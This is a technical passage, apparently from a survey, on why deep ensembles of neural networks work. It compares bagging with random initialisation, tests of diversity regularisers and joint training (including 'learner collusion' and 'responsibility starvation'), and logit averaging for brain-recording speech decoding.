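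Some of the evidence fits this explanation. On an artificial chain of 100 nodes, networks that ignored the graph disagreed freely on the nodes between the labelled ones, while message-passing networks disagreed less, and deeper ones hardly at all. In the main benchmark, the largest gain was on Chameleon, where linked nodes tend to have different labels. A network that captures such labels needs predictions with higher energy, which raises the limit on disagreement. But a higher limit doesn't guarantee more disagreement, as the study points out, and Chameleon is only one dataset.

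The theorem does not explain the small gains on MolHIV and QM9, because it concerns predictions for individual nodes and those datasets require one prediction per molecule. On PEMS, a Bayesian version of the same kind of network had a log loss of 1.32, against the ensemble's 2.39, so message passing does not by itself prevent useful uncertainty estimates. Smoothing is a plausible cause of the agreement on node-level tasks, but the study does not show that it is the main one.

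Averaging the members' weights into a single network usually gave worse predictions than any member, so the runs had reached different weights that computed nearly the same function. The best single runs sometimes matched the ensemble or came close. The study therefore suggests training several networks on graph data and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. This takes as much training computation as an ensemble, but only one network has to run at prediction time.

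## Random starts against bootstrap samples

Graph ensembles gained little because their members agreed too closely. The classical way to make members differ is bagging, which trains each one on its own bootstrap sample, a random draw of N examples with replacement from a training set of N. Fort and colleagues say bagging inspired deep ensembles. But in test after test, networks trained from random starts on all the data have done at least as well as bagged networks.

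### Breiman's case for bagging

Bagging helps only unstable learners, whose predictions can change a lot when the training set changes a little. For example, if a learner predicts the average of N observations, each with variance s², its prediction has variance s²/N over fresh datasets. The average of a bootstrap sample varies around the full sample's average with a further variance of about s²/N, so a bagged member has about twice the variance of the original learner. Averaging M bagged members gives a variance of about s²/N + s²/(NM), which approaches s²/N as M grows but never falls below it.

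Now suppose the learner predicts 1 if the sample's average is above some threshold and 0 if it is below, much as a decision tree does at a split. If the true mean lies exactly on the threshold, the prediction is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on a fresh dataset, so its variance is 0.25. A large bagged ensemble instead predicts the share of bootstrap samples whose average is above the threshold. When N is large, this share is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across fresh datasets, so its variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. Bagging therefore removes two thirds of the variance and leaves the mean prediction at 0.5. Breiman counted neural networks among the unstable learners, along with decision trees.

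Bagging imitates fresh datasets by resampling the one training set as if it were the whole population.

How much the averaging helps then depends on how strongly the members' predictions move together. Let each of M predictions have variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ, so that every pair has covariance ρσ². The variance of their sum contains M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, and dividing by M² gives the variance of their average:

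$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m\right) = \frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}$$

Adding members shrinks only the last term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.8, the variance is 0.84 with five members and approaches 0.8 as more are added. If ρ is 0.3, it is 0.44 with five members and approaches 0.3.

If a learner always produces the same model from the same data, members trained on one dataset are identical, so ρ is 1 and averaging does nothing. Bootstrap samples bring ρ below 1, but this doesn't help if σ² rises enough to cancel the gain, as it does for the stable learner. Its bagged members have a correlation of about one half, but each has twice the variance of the unbagged learner, so ρσ² is still exactly s²/N.

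Networks differ from such a learner because random starts already keep ρ below 1. In the invented regression example, the data variance was 1 and the training-run variance was 4, so σ² is 5 and ρ is 0.2. The term ρσ² is the data variance, and (1 − ρ)σ² is the training-run variance. (This ρ allows for chance in the training set as well as in the seed. For one fixed training set, independently trained networks have a correlation of 0.)

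Even for decision trees, bagging is only one way to lower the correlation. Breiman's random forests combined bagging with a random choice of features at each split. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite later work by Geurts and colleagues, who found bagging unnecessary if the choice of features is random enough.

### Why a bootstrap sample contains 63.2% of the examples

One draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/N. All N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, so the expected share of the training set that appears at least once is

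$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{N} \;\longrightarrow\; 1-e^{-1} \approx 0.632$$

The expected share of training examples that appear in a bootstrap sample converges quickly as N grows, from 65.1% for N = 10 to 63.4% for N = 100. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a bagged network is trained on about 31,600 different ones. About 18% of the images appear twice in its sample, and 8% three times or more.

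With five members, the chance that an example appears in none of the bootstrap samples is 0.368⁵, or 0.7%, so nearly every example is used to train at least one network. But each network trains on only 63.2% of the examples, and the members' mean loss reflects what each learned from that smaller set.

### Why the argument misfires for networks

Jensen's inequality also holds for bagged networks, but their mean loss is higher because each one trains on fewer distinct examples. Bagging lowers the ensemble's loss only if it widens the Jensen gap by more than it raises the mean loss. The numbers in this table are invented and are for ensembles of five networks.

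| Members | Mean log loss | Jensen gap | Ensemble's log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic learner, all data | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Deterministic learner, bagged | 1.05 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Networks from random starts, all data | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Networks from random starts, bagged | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Bagging raises the mean loss by 0.15 in both cases. The deterministic learner still benefits because its gap grows from 0 to 0.20, but the networks do worse. Their gap grows by only 0.10 because the random starts had already produced much of the disagreement.

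Bagging's disadvantage can shrink in larger ensembles, because its higher mean loss does not depend on M while its extra gap grows with M. By the 1 − 1/M law, the gaps with an unlimited number of networks would be about 0.19 for random starts and 0.31 for bagging. This would cut bagging's disadvantage from 0.05 to about 0.025. The result fits Fort and colleagues' remark that the bootstrap can hurt performance when ensembles are small.

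### Tests on real networks

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported, without giving figures, that bagging made their ensembles worse. They added that Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads Are Better than One*, had independently found that training from random starts on the whole dataset worked better than bagging. Lee and colleagues focused on accuracy rather than uncertainty.

Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, tried bagging with networks that estimated the strength of gravity from simulated pendulum measurements. Each network received 13 inputs, ten of them timings of the swing, and trained on 90,000 examples. Adding bagging to an ensemble of these networks did not improve the results.

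The fullest figures come from Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*. They tested seven combinations of network and dataset, using five networks and four datasets: film reviews (IMDB), the two sets of CIFAR photographs, and retinal scans graded for diabetic eye disease (EyePACS). For each combination, they trained one pool of networks on all the training data and another on bootstrap samples of the same size. They then drew five ensembles at random from each pool and averaged the results. The table gives test accuracy. The ensembles use weighted averages, with weights tuned on held-out data.

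| Dataset and network | Best single network | Ensemble, all data | Ensemble, bootstrap samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN-LSTM | 85.3% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 91.8% | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 94.3% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 96.1% | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 74.5% | 79.3% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 79.8% | 83.0% | 81.2% |
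| EyePACS, ResNet-50 | 89.5% | 91.1% | 89.4% |

Bagging was less accurate than random starts in all seven comparisons. In two of them, the bagged ensemble was also slightly less accurate than the best single network trained on all the data, much as in Breiman's regression example, where the single fit also had more data. The gap between bagging and random starts was largest on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. It was smallest on IMDB, possibly because the full-data networks there also set aside a fifth of their examples to decide when to stop training. Log loss could in principle rank the methods differently. Hauptvogel and Igel attribute the result to the trade-off in the invented table, because the bagged networks were individually worse and their presumably greater diversity did not make up for it.

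Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, tested whether bagging underperforms only because each member trains on fewer unique examples. After they adjusted for the number of unique examples, bootstrapped ensembles still had no advantage over simpler baselines. Resampling therefore seems to add little useful disagreement between members, which leads Nixon and colleagues to question the role of random data as a source of uncertainty in deep learning. Jain and Bates found that the seed accounts for most of the disagreement between classifiers. They point to a 2025 regression study by Jiménez and colleagues in which variability from training also often outweighed randomness in the data.

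### Reweighting the data instead of leaving some out

The Bayesian bootstrap keeps every example but gives each a random positive weight in the loss, with the weights summing to 1. Wu and Williamson (2024), in *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation*, argue that for many networks these weights eventually make no difference.

A small example shows how weights can wash out. Suppose a classifier has the logit wx + b, and the training set has one example of class 2 at x = 0 and one of class 1 at x = 2. The two classes are separable, so a larger w always allows a lower loss, and training keeps raising it. Let the class 1 example have r times the weight of the class 2 example. For a given large w, the best b puts the boundary between the classes at approximately

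$$x = 1 - \frac{\ln r}{2w}$$

If r is 4, the boundary is at 0.86 when w = 5 and at 0.99 when w = 50. The heavier example pushes the boundary away from itself early in training, but this effect fades as w grows, and the boundary approaches the midpoint, 1, whatever the examples' weights are.

Wu and Williamson use earlier results to extend this idea to deep networks. Their proposition covers homogeneous networks that can fit every training label and are trained on cross-entropy with weak regularisation. A network is homogeneous if scaling all its weights by a constant scales its output by a power of that constant. Under these conditions, training approaches a solution that separates the classes by the widest possible margin, and bounded example weights do not change that margin. An ordinary deep ensemble could therefore reach any network that the reweighted procedure can reach.

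Wu and Williamson checked this on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, with four members per ensemble. They trained each network until it fitted every training image, then for another 1,000 passes through the data. From random starts, the ordinary ensemble was slightly more accurate (99.33% against 99.17% on MNIST and 91.52% against 91.21% on Fashion-MNIST), while the reweighted one was slightly better calibrated. When both kinds of ensemble continued from fully trained networks, their accuracies differed by at most 0.02 percentage points. Wu and Williamson suggest that the weights may steer a network towards a different solution early in training, or that reweighted networks take longer to converge.

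This is strong evidence only for networks that fit their training data perfectly. If training stops early, or if the labels are too noisy to fit, the example weights can still change the solution the network reaches.

Wu and Williamson also draw a broader conclusion about Breiman's second premise. A bootstrap sample only repeats training examples, so it imitates fresh data poorly when a network has already fitted all of those examples. They instead add new examples to the original ones with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. With four members on CIFAR-100, this lowered log loss from 0.641 for an ordinary deep ensemble to 0.555, or about 9% more probability on the true class, but raised calibration error from 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, log loss fell from 0.109 to 0.085. Some of this improvement may come from better members rather than greater disagreement,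 since mixup also lowered a single network's log loss on CIFAR-100, though it raised that loss on CIFAR-10.

### Where resampling may still help

Bagging remains a sensible choice for learners with no randomness of their own. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give the example of a model that can be fit efficiently by convex optimization. All its training runs would reach the same solution, as in the first row of the invented table.

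Resampling can also show how much the predictions depend on the particular training set, which the spread of a deep ensemble does not capture. This matters most on small datasets. Sluijterman and colleagues used simulated targets to widen their confidence intervals. These targets serve the same purpose as resampling but avoid bagging's main drawback, because each network still trains on every input.

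A bootstrap sample also provides test data, because it leaves out about 37% of the training examples. Hauptvogel and Igel used these examples to compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a whole ensemble. The calculation requires data that neither network in each pair was trained on, and two bootstrap samples both leave out about 0.368², or 13.5%, of the training set. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed accuracy was 69.1%. It was 74.3% for networks trained on all the data, but computing that guarantee required test images from outside the training set.

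The evidence against bagging also has gaps. Nixon and colleagues tested small ensembles on tasks with little noise, and scored each prediction separately. Their experiments do not show whether resampling would help predict whether errors on several inputs will occur together, which may matter for a system that makes a series of decisions.

### Separate solutions from separate starts

If different data are unnecessary, the random start and the shuffling must make the members differ enough by themselves. Fort and colleagues compared the differences between independently trained networks with the differences among variants of a single trained network. They made the variants by moving the weights in random directions, switching off random units, or drawing new weights from one of two kinds of Gaussian fitted to the weights from late in training.

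They then placed every network on what they call the diversity–accuracy plane. One axis is the network's accuracy. The other is the share of test images on which it and a reference network choose different classes, divided by the network's error rate. They divide by the error rate because a worse network can differ more from the reference by making more random mistakes.

Two idealised curves mark out the plane. Let the reference have accuracy a*, the other network accuracy a, and let there be C classes. If their mistakes are independent, the share of images on which they differ is

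$$d_{\text{independent}} = a^*(1-a) + a(1-a^*) + (1-a^*)(1-a)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

The terms cover the images that only the reference gets right, those that only the other network gets right, and those on which both are wrong in different ways. At the other extreme, the second network is just the reference with some of its labels changed at random. Most of the reference's labels are right, so most changes do harm, and

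$$d_{\text{perturbed}} = \frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{Ca^*-1}$$

If there are ten classes and the reference network is 90% accurate, a randomly perturbed copy with 85% accuracy disagrees with the reference on 5.6% of images, and a copy that is still 90% accurate disagrees on none. Two 90% accurate networks that make independent mistakes would disagree on 18.9%.

On CIFAR-10, Fort and colleagues tested three networks with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Networks derived from a single trained network lost accuracy as they became more different from it, roughly as in the perturbed case. Networks trained from new random starts differed more at the same accuracy. This gap was clearer on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it tended to grow with the difficulty of the task and the power of the network.

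Networks trained in independent runs still make correlated mistakes. Summers and Dinneen trained CIFAR-10 networks that were about 90% accurate and found that they disagreed on 10.7% of images, a little over half of the 18.9% expected if their mistakes were independent.

The difference between separate starts and a single run was also large on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, which contains no digits, and tested them on images of house numbers. They measured how far five networks' predictions lay from their average by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergences. The total was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for snapshots of one run, and 0.034 for weights drawn from the simpler Gaussian. This helps explain why deep ensembles perform better on shifted data than methods that explore around one solution.

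Earlier work found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks, so the runs may not end in isolated valleys, even though the straight line between two networks crosses a region of high loss. Fort and colleagues followed such a path and found that accuracy stayed fairly constant along it while the predictions changed. Two networks can therefore be connected by a path of low loss and still be different functions.

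They also compared independent starts with a method that repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate to push a single run towards several solutions. On both CIFAR datasets, three independent ResNet-18 runs produced more diverse functions than three cycles within one run.

### Starting weights or data order

Varying only the starting weights or only the order of the data may be enough for an ensemble. Kim and colleagues tested this on language models with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens of web text. They trained five models with different starting weights and the same data order, five with different data orders and the same starting weights, and five that differed in both.

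| What varied | Standard deviation of the models' losses |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

If data order and starting weights had independent effects, their variances would add, and varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The measured value is lower, which suggests that their effects overlap, although five models are too few for a precise estimate. The loss after averaging matters more for an ensemble. Varying either source alone gave most of the benefit, and varying the data order helped somewhat more than varying the starting weights.

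Fort and colleagues found the opposite order in image classifiers, where the starting weights contributed more. They also found that shuffling matters more at high learning rates, because each small batch then moves the weights further. Different training settings may therefore explain part of the conflict, though neither study tests this. On graphics processors, their networks gave slightly different predictions even with the same starting weights and batches, while on Google's TPU chips such runs were identical. This fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that rounding alone can make two runs diverge.

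Shuffling and bagging both change which examples a network trains on at a given step, but shuffling uses every example equally often. If a new data order is enough to lead a run to a different solution, the ensemble gets its variety without leaving out any examples.

### The multi-view theory

Separate solutions explain how members can differ, but not why each should be right about images that the others get wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) proposed an explanation, which Kim and colleagues use to interpret their own ensembles. The theory assumes that the data have a "multi-view" structure, in which any one of several features is enough to classify the data well, but the best classifier uses all of them. For example, a car might be recognisable from its wheels or its headlights. A single network tends to learn only one such feature, and independently trained networks happen to learn different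 ones.

An invented example shows how this could produce a gain. Suppose each of ten classes has two features. Both are visible in 80% of images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%. Each network learns either the first feature of every class or the second, with equal probability. It gives the true class a probability of 0.99 when the feature it learned is visible, and gives every class 0.1 when it is not.

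| Prediction | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0.239 |
| Two networks that learned the same feature | 91% | 0.239 |
| Two networks that learned different features | 100% | 0.129 |

In the last row, each network recognises the images that the other cannot, and its confident prediction outweighs the other's uniform guess. Five networks would all learn the same feature only one time in sixteen, so an ensemble of five would usually learn both features.

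The example also suggests why bootstrap samples add so little. A resampled training set still contains both features in about the same proportions, so resampling has little effect on which one a network learns. That depends on the random start, and resampling only leaves the network with fewer distinct examples from which to learn its feature.

The explanation depends on its assumption about the data. If only one feature predicts the label, or if every network learns all the features, the members will agree and averaging will gain little. Whether photographs and text have enough of the assumed structure is an empirical question, and the disagreement that Fort and colleagues measured is compatible with other explanations.

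Results from joint training do fit the multi-view theory well. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks together to reduce the loss of their combined prediction, and the result was barely better than a single network. Kim and colleagues saw the same in early experiments with language models, where ten jointly trained networks beat one by only 0.02 in loss. The theory's explanation is that once one network's feature is enough to classify an example, the combined loss on that example is already small, so further training does little to make the other networks learn a second feature. Networks trained separately must each learn the whole task, and chance can lead them to different solutions.

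## Training members to disagree more

Many researchers have tried to gain more from averaging by training the members to disagree more than random initialization alone would make them. This approach seems promising because the ensemble's loss equals the members' mean loss minus the Jensen gap.

Krogh and Vedelsby proved the squared-error version of this identity in 1994. Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite it, wrongly, as the reason all ensembles work. A training method that widens the gap would improve the ensemble if the members' mean loss stayed the same, but the same probabilities determine both terms, so a method can rarely change one alone.

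### Confident, correct predictions have no room to differ

Suppose two members both give the true class a probability of 0.98. The furthest they can move apart without raising their mean loss is to 1 and 0.96, which lowers the ensemble's loss by only 0.0002 nats. If both instead start at 0.3, they can move to 1 and 0.09 without changing their mean loss, and the ensemble's loss falls by 0.597 nats.

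A training method that rewards disagreement cannot distinguish test images that leave room for disagreement from those that don't. In this invented example, it pushes two members apart on both kinds.

| Kind of image | Probabilities for the true class before | After | Jensen gap after | Change in the ensemble's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members confident and right | 0.98 and 0.98 | 0.98 and 0.90 | 0.001 | +0.042 |
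| Members unsure | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.50 and 0.18 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

The gap widens in both rows, but the ensemble improves only in the second. Its average loss falls by 0.042 if the members are confident and right on half the images, as weak networks might be, but rises by 0.025 if they are confident and right on 90% of the images.

### An experiment with 574 ensembles

Abe and colleagues tested this on a large scale in their 2023 study of predictive diversity. They added a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss, that rewarded or penalised disagreement by an adjustable amount. The simplest of their four regularisers uses the Jensen gap itself:

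$$\mathcal{L}_s = \text{mean member loss} - s \times \text{gap} = (1-s)\times\text{mean member loss} + s\times\text{ensemble loss}$$

At s = 0, each member trains on its own loss, as in the standard recipe. A positive s rewards disagreement and a negative s penalises it. At s = 1, the networks train together on only the loss of their averaged prediction, which is called joint training. The other three regularisers replace the gap with the spread of the true-class probabilities, the distance of each member's prediction from the average of the others, or the entropy measure that Jain and Bates used.

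They trained 574 ensembles on four image datasets. Each ensemble had four members, or three on ImageNet. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18, DenseNet and WideResNet. They counted an ensemble as better or worse than standard ensembles if its accuracy differed from theirs by more than two standard errors.

Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 small-network ensembles (an appendix table gives 66 of 85, or 78%), but it worsened 61% of 134 large-network ensembles and made no significant difference to another 29%. Penalising disagreement had nearly the opposite effect. It harmed 56% of 82 small-network ensembles and helped only 4%, while 74% of 149 large-network ensembles did as well as before or better. Log loss, Brier score and calibration error followed similar trends.

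On ImageNet, ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks followed the pattern of the large networks.

| Weight on the gap, s | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70.16% |
| 0.5 | 71.10% |
| 0 (standard training) | 71.49% |
| −0.1 | 71.37% |

These figures have no error bars because of the compute required, so the difference between the last two rows may be noise. The drop of 1.33 points at s = 0.9 is less likely to be noise, since it fits the trend on the smaller datasets.

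The results also depended on the regulariser. Among small networks, rewarding spread in the probabilities that members gave the true class helped all 20 ensembles, but rewarding each member's distance from the others helped 10 of 23 and harmed 11. All four regularisers harmed large networks more often than they helped.

### Testing the explanation

Abe and colleagues give an explanation similar to the invented example. Most predictions of a large classifier are confident and correct, so more disagreement mainly makes good predictions worse. For instance, an ensemble of ResNet-50 networks made about 55% of its ImageNet predictions with confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were right.

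The researchers checked how a standard ensemble classified the test images on which the regularised members disagreed most. It classified most of them correctly, so the regulariser had mostly added disagreement where there was no error to fix. The same was true of small networks, but they make fewer confident predictions, so the added disagreement can harm them less.

If confidence is the cause, disagreement should harm large networks less when their outputs have no upper limit. With a squared-error loss, one member can overshoot and another undershoot, and the errors cancel. Abe and colleagues therefore retrained large image classifiers with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Rewarding disagreement then improved 12 of 16 ensembles. This is good evidence for the explanation, although changing the loss also affects learning in other ways.

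Label smoothing gave weaker support. It discourages extreme confidence by training a classifier towards slightly less than full probability on the true class. With smoothing, rewarding disagreement did less harm, but accuracy still fell as the reward grew. Lower confidence therefore seems to account for only part of the difference, at least at the one level of smoothing tested.

They hypothesise that penalising disagreement was harmless in large networks because the penalty may reduce variance in the same way as making a network larger, but they did not test this.

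### Mixing architectures

Ensembles can also gain disagreement without a regulariser, by combining different architectures that perform about equally well. Abe and colleagues used 31 architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and 92 trained on ImageNet. They built 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each with four networks of similar performance, and compared them with ensembles of four separately trained networks of the same architecture.

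For a given mean member loss, the mixed ensembles usually had a slightly lower ensemble loss. But this advantage shrank as the members improved, because strong networks of different designs make very similar predictions. The ensembles with the best members performed best, even though they had some of the smallest Jensen gaps. This also held on shifted test images.

The result is compatible with Zaidi and colleagues' finding that mixed ensembles had lower log loss than an ensemble of the single best architecture. Their candidates came from one search space and one training procedure, so they probably differed much less in quality than an AlexNet and a ResNet-152 do. A team with several equally good designs should mix them, but if it can make only one improvement, it should probably improve the members.

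Decision trees behave differently. Among the random forests that Abe and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, the best also had the largest gap. To find where the behavior changes, they varied the size of a simple classifier. As it grew, the gap widened until the model could fit every training example, then narrowed. The ensemble kept improving, at first because its members disagreed more and later because the members themselves improved. Advice to seek diversity comes largely from research on weak learners like trees, for which it is correct.

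### Disagreement on meaningless inputs

One way to avoid the problem is to reward disagreement only on inputs that have no correct answer. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, fed their networks images of random pixels during training and rewarded the members for giving these images different logits. They compared this with three regularisers that reward disagreement on the training images, using ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10.

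| Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, most corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ensemble | 93.6% | 54.3% |
| Disagreement on training images (three methods) | 93.3% to 93.4% | 53.8% to 54.9% |
| Disagreement on random pixels | 93.3% | 57.9% |

None of the methods improved accuracy on ordinary images, which agrees with the findings of Abe and colleagues. But training members to disagree on random pixels raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3.6 points over the standard ensemble. That gain is well beyond the variation between the three runs of each method, which had a standard deviation of 1.0 point for the standard ensemble and 0.4 for this one. A regulariser can therefore make an ensemble more robust without improving it on familiar data. It is unclear whether larger networks would gain as much, since ResNet-20 is small by current standards.

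### Joint training

Setting s = 1 trains the members directly on the loss of the averaged prediction, which is the loss engineers care about, but this has performed poorly in experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li found that ten jointly trained networks were barely better than one (see the previous section). *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared joint with separate training on ImageNet for eight architectures, averaging probabilities in both cases. Separate training had higher top-1 accuracy for every architecture, by 4.2 to 13.6 points. Four of the comparisons are below.

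| Ensemble | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ResNet-34 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| 5 ResNet-18 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| 3 DenseNet | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| 5 SqueezeNet | 56.25% | 42.69% |

Values of s above 1 are worse still, because the training loss then has no minimum. The mean loss gets a negative weight, so training can lower this loss without limit by pushing one member's probability for the true class toward 0. The mean loss then grows toward infinity, while the ensemble's loss stays finite as long as another member gives the true class some probability.

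Jeffares and colleagues attribute the failure at s = 1 to what they call learner collusion. Suppose the true value in a regression problem is 10 and the ensemble has two members, which could predict 10 and 10, 4 and 16, or −90 and 110. The average is 10 in every case, so the joint loss is 0, whereas the mean squared errors under separate training would be 0, 36 and 10,000. Joint training therefore allows the members to drift far apart, with offsets that cancel on the training data. These offsets look like diversity but carry no information about new inputs.

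They looked for this in small networks trained on four regression datasets and found three signs of it. First, as s approached 1, the gap between the members rose abruptly, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error. Second, much of this gap was trivial, since about half of it at s = 1 disappeared when they subtracted a constant from each member's predictions, chosen to leave the ensemble's prediction unchanged. Third, the members had become dependent on each other, since removing a random share of them after training raised the error sharply when s was close to 1 and hardly at all otherwise.

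As expected, jointly trained ensembles of image classifiers had a larger gap between training and test loss than separately trained ones on both CIFAR datasets. Jeffares and colleagues tried to prevent collusion by leaving out randomly chosen members at each training step, so that no network could depend on another to cancel its offset. This narrowed the gap, but the ensemble was no better overall because each member trained on fewer examples, as in bagging, and was therefore weaker.

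### When joint training helps

Earlier work had found that the outcome depends on network size. Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, varied s for ensembles that average logits. They trained 256 networks with four hidden units each on Fashion-MNIST. Separate training gave an error of 16.3%, and s = 0.95 cut it to 10.3%. A network that small cannot solve the task alone, so it gains from being trained as part of a larger model.

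DenseNets on CIFAR-100 behaved differently. The table gives error rates for three ensembles that used about the same amount of memory.

| Weight on the gap, s | 16 small networks | 8 medium networks | 4 large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate) | 25.0% | 19.9% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 23.5% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| 1 (joint) | 29.6% | 25.7% | 22.1% |

Only the smallest networks gained from a partly joint loss, and fully joint training was the worst choice in every column of the results table. Webb and colleagues noticed that in jointly trained ensembles of large networks, one member performed well and all the others poorly. The member that was ahead after three passes through the data always dominated at the end.

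### Which members the training signal reaches

The gradient, which training uses to update each weight, helps explain why one member can dominate. Suppose there are two classes, and two members assign the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. The table shows the size of the gradient on each member's logit for the true class, calculated with formulas that Jeffares and colleagues derive.

| Training loss | Member at 0.9 | Member at 0.001 |
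|---|---|---|
| Separate (s = 0) | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| Joint, averaged probabilities (s = 1) | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Mostly joint, averaged probabilities (s = 0.9) | 0.095 | 0.051 |
| Joint, averaged logits (s = 1) | 0.457 | 0.457 |

Separate training gives the bad member the largest gradient. Joint training on averaged probabilities makes that gradient about 450 times smaller, because it multiplies each member's gradient by that member's share of the total probability the members give to the true class. The bad member's share here is 0.1%.

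Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026) call this responsibility starvation in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*. They consider it the main reason joint training on averaged probabilities fails. They tested it on language models, using ensembles of eight low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of one fixed model. In a jointly trained ensemble built on Llama 3.2-3B, one adapter had a share below 1% on three quarters of the 10,042 test questions from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark.

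Their remedy is to mix a little of the members' own losses back in (s = 0.9), so that every member keeps a minimum share of the gradient. Across four language models and eight benchmarks, this gave a lower held-out ensemble loss than s = 1 on every model, and a much lower one on three.

Lin and colleagues dispute the collusion account, which implies that joint training should do well on the training data and fail only on new data. In their runs with Qwen3-4B, joint training (s = 1) had the highest ensemble loss of the six settings they tried, even on the training data, so it had failed to find a good solution. Jeffares and colleagues also saw slower progress on the training data, but their jointly trained classifiers eventually reached a low training loss and still did worse on test images. Both problems may be real, with starvation mattering more in short fine-tuning runs and overfitting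 in long runs from scratch.

This form of starvation cannot explain Webb and colleagues' results, because with averaged logits every member receives the same gradient. In their case, the shared gradient vanishes as soon as the average is confident, so once one network has learned the task, the rest stop learning. For example, if one member has a logit of 20 for the true class and an untrained member has 0, the average is 10 and the ensemble gives the true class a probability of 0.99995. The gradient is then about 0.00002, whereas separate training would give the untrained member a gradient of 0.25.

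### A record from averaging logits during training

*Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (October 2026) is an exception to these failures. It uses magnetoencephalography, which measures the faint magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head, to identify which of 39 speech sounds a person was hearing. A single recording is too noisy for this, so researchers combine many recordings of the same sound. The method passes each recording through the same network, averages the logits, and trains on the loss of the average, as joint training does with s = 1.

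With 100 recordings per sound, the new method reached a balanced accuracy (the average over classes of the share of examples classified correctly) of 64.1%. The method that won a 2025 competition on this task reached 46.7% on the same test data. Averaging the recordings before they entered the network was a stronger baseline at 56.5%, and the new method's gain over it is 7.6 points, which is still substantial. By the paper's count, logit averaging was best in six of seven settings. The exception was a task with imagined digits, where it scored 41.8% and a network trained on single recordings, with its probabilities averaged afterwards, scored 52.6%.

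The paper's explanation is based on how much each recording contributes to the gradient. When a network trains on single recordings, a recording that it already classifies well contributes almost nothing. When the logits are averaged over a group, every recording in the group keeps contributing until the group's prediction is right. The network can therefore learn outputs that work well together even if they are poor individually.

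Their measurements on recognising ten common words fit this description.

| | Trained on averaged logits | Trained on single recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one recording | 27.2% | 30.8% |
| Calibration error on one recording | 62.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Accuracy on ten recordings | 56.4% | 40.3% |
| Calibration error on ten recordings | 16.2 points | 27.2 points |

The paper argues from this that learner collusion cannot fully explain why joint training fails. If members move apart while the ensemble's loss stays the same, their mean loss must rise by as much as the gap does, so the movement doesn't improve the joint objective. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that joint training doesn't reward collusion. Joint training doesn't penalise collusion either, and the cancelling offsets that Jeffares and colleagues measured can arise without a reward.

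The speech result also differs from a deep ensemble in two ways that probably matter. The members are one network applied to different recordings, so no member can learn the task while the others stay untrained. The recordings also carry separate evidence, whereas the members of a deep ensemble all see the same input. If each of 100 independent recordings favours the right one of two classes with log-odds of 0.05 (a probability of 0.512), together they justify log-odds of 5 (a probability of 0.993). An average of 100 logits can reach 5 only if the individual logits are about 100 times larger than each recording justifies, and training on the average allows the network to produce such logits. This would produce the pattern in the table, with overconfident single predictions and better-calibrated groups.

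None of the six methods in the comparison trains on single recordings and then averages logits, which would have been a useful control. Without it, the results do not separate the benefit of averaging during training from the benefit of averaging logits instead of probabilities. That matters because averaging probabilities failed on speech sounds, where the network almost always chose one of the four most common sounds.

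## An ensemble or one larger network

Jensen's inequality compares an ensemble with its own members, not with one larger network trained using the same total compute. In image classification, one wide network has matched an ensemble closely, even on individual images. But when language models train repeatedly on a limited amount of text, ensembles have clearly beaten larger single networks.

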